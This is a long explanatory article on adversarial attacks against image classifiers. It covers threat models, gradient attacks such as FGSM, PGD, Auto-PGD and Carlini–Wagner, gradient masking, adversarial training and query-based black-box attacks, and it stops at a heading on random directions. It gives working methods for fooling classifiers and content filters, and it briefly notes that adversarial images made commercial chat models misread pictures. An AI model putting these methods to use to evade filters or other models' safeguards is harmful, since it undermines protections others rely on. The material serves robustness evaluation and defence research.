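# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and how to test defences against attackers who adapt

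## What is an adversarial example, and what may the attacker know?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label, such as "school bus" or "ostrich", from a fixed list. An attacker can often change the label by altering a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

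Adversarial examples matter partly for security, since someone may want a banned picture to pass a content filter. Engineers also want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, and random testing is a poor way to find out. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and a deliberate search can do far better.

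### Pixels, logits and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high has 784 of them, one per pixel, each a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072. Programs usually divide each value by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why papers often use fractions like 8/255.

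A neural-network classifier uses this list to calculate one raw score per class, called a logit. The constants in the calculation, called weights, come from training. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the logits are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

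The loss is a single number for how wrong the classifier's answer is. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the picture does show a cat, the loss here is about 0.17. If something pushed the cat's probability down to 10%, the loss would be 2.3. During training, a program works out how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and work out how the loss changes with each pixel value. This gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening that value raises the loss, and gradient attacks use these entries to change the image in ways that raise it.

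### How researchers found them

The idea is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s official taxonomy of the field, traces such attacks back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. In 2004 and 2005, two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past simple filters. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to the common practice of dating the field from 2014, when attacks on deep networks drew wide attention.

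Two groups independently developed the gradient method in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published at a conference in 2013) started with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Following the gradient turned a 3 into an image that the classifier labelled 7, although it looked only slightly like a 7. The paper's main target was software that detects malicious PDF files. The linear detectors almost always failed once the attacker had added five to ten keywords to a file. Neural networks were harder to fool at first, apparently because their scores were flat around many of the malicious files, so the gradient gave no direction to follow. Adding a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones gave the attack a direction again.

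In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and extended work on the problem to photographs. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried. In one set, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than two steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

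They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) accordingly describes the perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case".

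### The definition, and the budget

The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. That wording puts no limit on the modification. An experiment needs one, since an attacker with no limit could just swap the cat for a photograph of a dog. Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the classifier. The usual formal definition calls $x'$ an adversarial example if

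$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y .$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ in advance and needs $f(x') = t$, which is harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that papers tend to report whichever goal makes the stronger claim. A targeted success is also an untargeted success, so papers proposing attacks usually report targeted ones. It follows that a model that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones, so papers proposing defences usually report tests against untargeted attacks.

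The subscript $p$ indicates how the change is measured, and three measures (norms) are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. If an attacker raises one value by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, the ℓ∞ size is 4, the ℓ2 size is 5 and the ℓ0 size is 2.

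The most common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Under it, a pixel value of 100 may change to anything between 92 and 108, and a value of 250 to anything between 242 and 255, the maximum. The attacker may change every value by the full 8 steps at once, which on a 3,072-value image gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255, or a single value by 127. A result measured under one norm therefore can't be used in place of a result measured under the other.

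Most comparisons use four public collections of labelled images. MNIST holds handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and the version of ImageNet that classifiers use holds full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of defended models and fixed standard budgets for the last three collections. The leaderboard does not include MNIST, and most papers that use MNIST follow Madry and colleagues' 2017 work on adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples), which allowed a budget of 0.3.

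| Dataset | Typical image | Numbers per image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | ℓ∞ 0.3 (about 76/255) |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 after resizing, colour | 150,528 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

The usual perturbation limit also varies between areas of research. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) reviews attacks that use images made on one model to fool another. It uses a limit of 16/255, four times the leaderboard's, on 1,000 ImageNet-type images and describes this as common practice.

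All these thresholds are meant to keep the change too small to alter what the picture shows. Nobody thinks that real attackers obey them. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded attacker "highly limited" but defend the setting, arguing that it is precise enough to test and that a model that fails here will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy

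Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attacker finds adversarial examples for 360 of those 900. The model still classifies the other 540 correctly under attack, so its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 54%. Both percentages are out of all 1,000 images, so the 100 that the model misclassified without an attack count as errors in both.

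Papers about attacks often report an attack success rate instead, which can use a different denominator. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides an untargeted attack's successes by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack. For the same run, that gives 360 out of 900, or 40%. Subtracting this rate from 100% would overstate robust accuracy by six percentage points.

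The invented figures are fairly close to real ones. Bunzel (2026) averaged the accuracies of 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard at ℓ∞ 8/255 in *VanillaBench*, and got 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

These robust accuracy figures are all upper bounds. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation that the budget allows. With a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR image, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so the number of permitted versions of the image can have about 3,780 digits. An attack tries a tiny fraction of them. Finding one that the model misclassifies proves that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. The 540 images that survived the attack therefore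 show only that true robust accuracy is at most 54%. If a better attack breaks another 50 images, the figure drops to 49% even though the model has not changed.

Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly for norm-bounded perturbations is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in every case), even for a network with a single layer. Certified methods instead prove that no perturbation within the budget can succeed on a given image. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is often far below the true value.

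### What the attacker can see

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide these assumptions into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal can be targeted or untargeted, while the norm and budget describe the attacker's capabilities. The NIST taxonomy classifies all the attacks discussed here as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters inputs to a trained model. Attacks that tamper with the training data are classified separately as poisoning. The attacker's knowledge can be divided into ordered levels.

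The white-box attacker knows the most about the model, has its weights, and can compute any gradient. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks as assuming "full knowledge about the ML system". They concede that this is a very strong assumption but say its purpose is to test a system against the worst case.

An attack made without access to the model's internals is a black-box attack. For example, a company might label pictures over the internet but keep its model private. If the service returns "cat 0.91, dog 0.06", a customer can mount a score-based attack, making small changes to the picture and tracking how the scores change. If it returns only "cat", the customer is limited to a decision-based attack, in which most small changes to the picture leave the label the same. A transfer attack needs no answers from the service. The attacker prepares the images on a surrogate, a different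 model to which they have full access, and hopes the images will also fool the target.

Attackers with limited knowledge of a model can still fool it, and these attacks work on more than toy classifiers. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, made commercial chat models misread images by using publicly available image encoders to prepare the images.

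This ranking of attackers is a little misleading at the bottom, because a transfer attacker cannot see the target's answers but may have things that a querying attacker does not. Dong and colleagues, for instance, assume that transfer attackers have the target's training data. Many real situations fall between the categories and are usually called grey-box. The attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or may have data resembling the training set. In their 2013 PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues gave one attacker only 100 sample files, labelled by the target, to train a surrogate on. That attacker succeeded only slightly less often than one with perfect knowledge.

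The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box are used inconsistently in borderline cases. Biggio and Roli class many surrogate attacks as grey-box, while Wang and colleagues class transfer attacks as black-box. Under the NIST definitions, an attacker who has all the weights but not the training data is grey-box, though in most papers on image classifiers this would count as white-box. The sensible convention for image attacks is that a white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients and a black-box attacker has neither. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. As Biggio and Roli observe, anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

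### Access is one thing, adaptation another

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it to get round a specific defence. This is separate from access, which is what the attacker can see. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), adaptive attacks generally use tools similar to those of ordinary attacks and differ in their aim.

People often conflate white-box and adaptive attacks, even in reference works. Vassilev and colleagues include adaptive attacks in their definition of white-box, and Dong and colleagues do much the same. The term "zero-knowledge attacker" is even more confusing, because Biggio and Roli use it for someone who can only query the model, whereas Carlini and colleagues use it for someone who doesn't know that a defence is there.

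Take a purification defence, which processes each image to remove any perturbation before the classifier sees it. All four combinations are possible:

| | Not fitted to the defence | Fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | A standard gradient attack with default settings, run on the defended model | A gradient attack with a loss or a gradient approximation designed to get past the cleaning step |
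| **Black-box** | A published query or transfer attack, run as it comes | A transfer attack whose surrogate includes its own copy of the cleaning step |

The top-left cell is the most likely to mislead. Its attacker has every weight, so the test sounds severe, but a default attack may fail because of a quirk of the defence that a few hours' thought would have got round. In the bottom-right cell, the attacker can adapt without the weights because adapting only requires knowing how the defence works in general. Carlini and colleagues hold that it is unreasonable to expect this to stay secret, even when the weights do.

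The name of an algorithm also does not determine which cell an attack belongs in. Tramèr and colleagues had full access to the defences they studied, including the source code. When a defence made the loss hard to differentiate, they sometimes used a score-based or decision-based method, designed for attackers who can see only the model's outputs. These attacks were still white-box and adaptive, because the researchers knew from their access to the defence that the gradient would be no use.

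## How does an attacker with full access find an adversarial image?

The standard white-box attacks all start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. They differ in which loss they use and how far they follow the gradient before recalculating it.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Suppose the input is a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. To push the total down, the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by ε and raises each value that has a negative weight by ε. With ε = 8/255, one such change moves the total by only 0.0003. But all 3,072 changes push the same way, so together they move it by

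$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

An image that scored 0.9 for "cat" is now classified as "dog", though no pixel has visibly changed. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.017.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule. If an attacker can change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$, and the weights have average size $m$, the attacker can move the weighted sum by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even if $\epsilon$ stays the same. When they attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

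A neural network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function may approximate its loss $L$ fairly well. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

Each term of the sum depends on one pixel value only, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, the best choice is +ε where $g_i$ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

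$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)) .$$

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, because the ℓ∞ budget allows every pixel value to change by the full ε, regardless of how much that value matters. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Even so, at ε = 0.25 it made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit networks misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

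They took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation is in some doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the logit of the wrong class along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). Both results can hold, since the logit can change slope slightly at many boundaries and still rise steadily, which is enough for the attack to work.

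### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget in a single step, based on one gradient. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) points out that its inventors meant it to illustrate linearity, not to serve as a strong test. When Carlini and Wagner used FGSM to try to make classifiers assign randomly chosen wrong classes, it succeeded for only 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on ε. An attack that took many small steps succeeded every time.

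Small steps help because the gradient describes the loss only near the current image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how poorly the gradient can predict the effect of larger changes, when an attacker may change a few pixels to any colour. On nine CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the predicted and true effects of such a change had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28. The signs of the gradient's values were more useful than their sizes. Choosing a pixel's colour by the signs gave the best of eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

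The standard many-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Earlier researchers had already repeated FGSM in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and studied how reliably the search works. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
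2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget: reset any value that has gone more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and do the same for any value below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times. Then, if there is time, start again from a new random point.

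In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right).$$

For example, if a pixel has the value 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the random start might move it to 105. Two steps with positive gradients raise it to 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient at the new image is negative, the next step lowers the value to 106. FGSM cannot reverse direction like this because it takes only one step. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε.

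An attack that takes very small steps may use them all before it reaches the best part of the permitted region, while very large steps jump from one edge to the other. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 during training, so a pixel value can move up to 14 of the 16 levels between the two edges.

Restarts guard against a search that ends on a poor local peak. An image counts as broken if any run breaks it. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but at very similar losses and with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Restarts still helped. A defended MNIST model kept 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each. Carlini recommends at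 least 10 random starts and about 1,000 steps, since any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

The conjecture has held up well for models trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. One such model, which Ma, Huang and colleagues trained for *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), had an accuracy of 45.3% under PGD and 44.5% under the strongest single attacks they tried. The conjecture has failed badly for some other defended models, partly because of PGD's loss and step size.

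### Which loss to climb

Cross-entropy is the obvious loss to use, because the model's developers have usually trained with it. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When a model is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so each term of the gradient has a factor close to zero. An attack that uses only the gradient's signs can work with a tiny gradient, but not with one that the computer rounds to zero. For example, the earlier cat picture has logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 doesn't change the label it gives to any image, so the model is exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of "dog" on this picture falls from 11% to about $10^{-87}$,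 which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The whole gradient becomes zero, and PGD stays where it started.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence on which almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD achieved little. When they divided the model's logits by a constant, which does not change its predictions, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. The defence was a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients do not help the attacker find them.

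Carlini and Wagner's remedy was to leave out the softmax and compare logits directly. In its untargeted form, their loss is the margin between the best wrong class and the true one:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

For the cat picture, the margin is 2 − 4 = −2, and it becomes positive exactly when the model gets the image wrong. Its gradient doesn't fade as the model's confidence grows. The margin was chosen by comparing seven candidate objectives on the same attack. With the margin calculated from logits, the attack reached a randomly chosen target class for every MNIST image, compared with only 44% when the margin was calculated from probabilities. The attack also always succeeded with cross-entropy, but needed changes about 25% larger than with the logit margin. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports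 a similar effect on a CIFAR-10 model, where the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 88.6% when its objective used probabilities or cross-entropy instead of logits.

The Carlini–Wagner loss still depends on the scale of the logits (multiplying them by 100 turns −2 into −200), and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. Their own difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, removes the dependence by dividing by another difference:

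$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The cat picture scores −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67, whatever constant multiplies the logits. The third-largest logit is there for a reason. With the second-largest in its place, the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image and would have no slope to climb. Across 43 defended models, the Carlini–Wagner loss was never more than 5 points better than DLR on any model and was up to 21 points worse.

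### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and searches for the highest loss within it. Carlini and Wagner designed their loss for a different kind of attack, which searches for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class $t$. Such minimum-norm attacks go back to the first work on photographs in 2013. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\right).$$

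The second term is positive until class $t$ has the highest logit and zero from then on, so once the attack succeeds, only the size of the change is left to reduce. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search never leaves the original image, and if it is too large, the early steps head straight for the wrong class without keeping the change small. The attack therefore tries 20 values of $c$ for each image to narrow down the smallest that works, and runs up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value. A change of variables keeps the pixels valid. The search runs over a number $w$ for each pixel value and sets that value to $(\tanh w + 1)/2$, which always lies between 0 and 1.

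Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks found changes two to ten times smaller than the best earlier attacks. Their ℓ∞ attack could give an ImageNet photograph any chosen label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one step out of 255. DeepFool, an earlier and much faster method, treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. On CIFAR-10, its average ℓ2 change was 0.85, compared with 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's attack when it targeted the easiest class to reach.

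A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and those distances give robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest change found for an image has size 0.3, the attack fails at a budget of 0.2 and succeeds at 0.5. PGD has to run again for each budget, but it takes far less computation and doesn't have to shrink a change that already succeeds. It is hard to say which formulation gives the stronger attack at a fixed budget. In the tests of pixel-sparse attacks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a recent minimum-norm attack failed on at least 1.8 times as many images as the standard set of attacks did. A fixed-budget version of PGD did no better than the minimum-norm attack, so the formulation alone can't explain the weakness.

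### Letting the attack choose its own step size

PGD uses a fixed step size that the user has to tune, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein also observed that PGD's loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running many steps is little evidence that the attack was thorough. With their Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the entire permitted range in one move. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and then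 closely around the most promising point. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one (momentum), which steadies the large early steps.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on the same 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where a very large fixed step worked best. The choice of loss made more difference than the step rule. Average robust accuracy under the most reliable fixed-step version was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR, compared with 54.0% and 48.5% under Auto-PGD.

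Targeted runs lower the figure further. The attacker runs Auto-PGD once for each of several wrong classes and keeps any success, as AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks, does with nine target classes. This is slow. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, get most of the benefit from one untargeted run. Their simplest variant uses cross-entropy for the opening gradient calculation and DLR for the rest. A refined variant adds a few early steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class, until that class stops changing from one step to the next. These are their results for one defended CIFAR-10 model:

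| Attack (100 steps) | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Refined variant | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The refined variant comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time. The gap was at most 0.7 points across all 12 models tested. The time saving was smaller on the four models tested with five restarts, where the refined variant took a little over half as long as the targeted attack. The order of the losses also affects the result. With DLR first and cross-entropy afterwards, accuracy on the model in the table was 69.55%.

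### Imbalanced gradients

Even with a sensible loss and step size, a gradient attack can go in the wrong direction. An attacker can increase the margin loss by raising the highest wrong logit or by lowering the true one. Ma and colleagues describe how the attack can fail when these two aims conflict and one has a much steeper gradient. Suppose an image has a single pixel value, which the attacker may move by up to 2 either way. Moving right lowers the wrong logit slowly and the true logit faster, so the loss rises at first and the attack goes right. It reaches the edge of the allowed range without changing the label. If it had gone left, the wrong logit would have risen above the true one before the attack reached the other edge.

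Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients. Their Margin Decomposition attack follows only one of the two parts for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then follows the full margin. It switches which part it starts with at each restart. They tested 17 defended CIFAR-10 models. In the most striking case, a model trained with adversarial interpolation had 73.05% accuracy under PGD and 45.07% under Margin Decomposition. For six of the 17 models, accuracy was more than 2 percentage points lower under Margin Decomposition than under the best of four other untargeted attacks.

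More restarts, more steps and momentum don't solve the problem. On 1,000 images, the adversarial interpolation model still had 70.7% accuracy after 100 restarts of 400 steps each, and adding momentum made PGD slightly weaker. In the four models that Ma and colleagues checked, the gradients were informative, but their sum pointed in the wrong direction. These models also showed none of the common warning signs of masked gradients: many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, attacks with an unlimited budget always succeeded, and neither random search nor black-box attacks did better than PGD.

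One likely cause is label smoothing, which trains a model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. This makes the wrong classes' logits more alike, so the true logit dominates the gradient. When Ma and colleagues added heavy label smoothing to an undefended model, its accuracy rose from 0% to 10.9% under PGD but stayed at 0% under their own attack, Margin Decomposition. With label smoothing, an adversarially trained model's accuracy rose by almost 6 points under PGD and fell slightly under Margin Decomposition.

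Targeted attacks avoid most of the problem but need more computation. A targeted version of Auto-PGD reduced the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy to 37.53%, and a targeted version of Margin Decomposition did no better. Imbalance is therefore mainly a problem for quick, untargeted tests. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested their faster attack on 12 models, but these included none of the six that Ma and colleagues identified, so it is unclear whether its results would stay so close to the targeted attack's on those six.

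### Adversarial training: using the attack to build the defence

Developers can run the same attack while they train a model. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem, with θ for the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on one image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training to reduce the average of those losses. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with the results, and adjusts the weights as usual. If PGD finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth, the gradient at that maximum is the right one for updating the weights. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

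The attack used during training has to be strong enough. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut one digit network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained against FGSM learn to handle only the narrow set of images it produces and have no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD gave a CIFAR-10 model with 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255. The network also has to be large. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label.

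The attack also makes this training slow, since every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) reports that Mądry and colleagues' 7-step training took about four days on one graphics processor. It proposes using a single backward pass to update both the image and the weights, and repeating each batch several times so that the changes to the image build up. *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes that this still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, compared with minutes and hours respectively for standard training. Computing time remains a constraint, and *Generalist++* (2025) cut the inner attack from 10 steps to 3 for its ImageNet experiments.

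Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that more compute helps adversarial training, though less than it helps standard training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much compute as a normal one. They trained their best CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, using over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and it reached 74% robust accuracy. They extrapolated that the same methods would need about $10^{30}$ operations to match people and would level off near 90%, as people do. In a small study, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels, which means that the inner maximisation sometimes changes what an image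 shows.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a typical loss of about 8 points. Bunzel compared 184 leaderboard models with undefended models of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, 3.5 points at ℓ2 0.5, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss shrinks to 14.0 points and the others hardly change. Two of the 184 models beat their undefended counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

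## How can an attacker succeed with only the model's answers?

The gradient attacks need the model's weights. An attacker without them has to work from queries, which are images sent to the model to get its answers. The number of queries an attack takes depends mostly on whether each answer includes class scores or only a label.

### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

An attacker who sees scores can measure each entry of the gradient directly. They query the model with one pixel value slightly raised, query it again with that value slightly lowered, and divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two points:

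$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h\,e_i) - L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h} .$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 at pixel value $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $h$ is a small number. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this finite-difference formula with $h = 0.0001$ to run Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack without the weights. That attack compares logits, which a service may not reveal, so they compared the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Two log-probabilities differ by exactly as much as the two logits do. In the earlier cat picture, the logarithm of 84% divided by 11% is about 2, the gap between the logits of 4 and 2. Rounding is more of a problem, because if a service reports only "cat 0.91, dog 0.06", changing one pixel value by 0.0001 will almost never change those numbers.

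The method also needs very many queries. One gradient takes two queries per input value, or 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. A white-box attacker gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass. Running 100 steps of PGD on the ImageNet image would take about 30 million queries.

At each step, ZOO picks 128 pixel values, estimates the gradient for those alone, and changes only those. For ImageNet, it also searches for a coarse 32 by 32 perturbation and enlarges it to cover the picture. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 change of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box attack it is based on. On Inception-v3, an undefended ImageNet network, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with changes about three times as large as the white-box attack's. The limit was 1,500 steps, or up to 384,000 queries,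 per image.

Targeted attacks were harder still. Chen and colleagues tried to get a photograph of a bagel, on which their untargeted attack had failed, labelled "grand piano". The attack succeeded within their limit of 20,000 steps only if they refined the coarse grid in stages, which led to a first success at step 17,403. When they also concentrated on the regions where the perturbation was already changing most, it succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

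### Random directions

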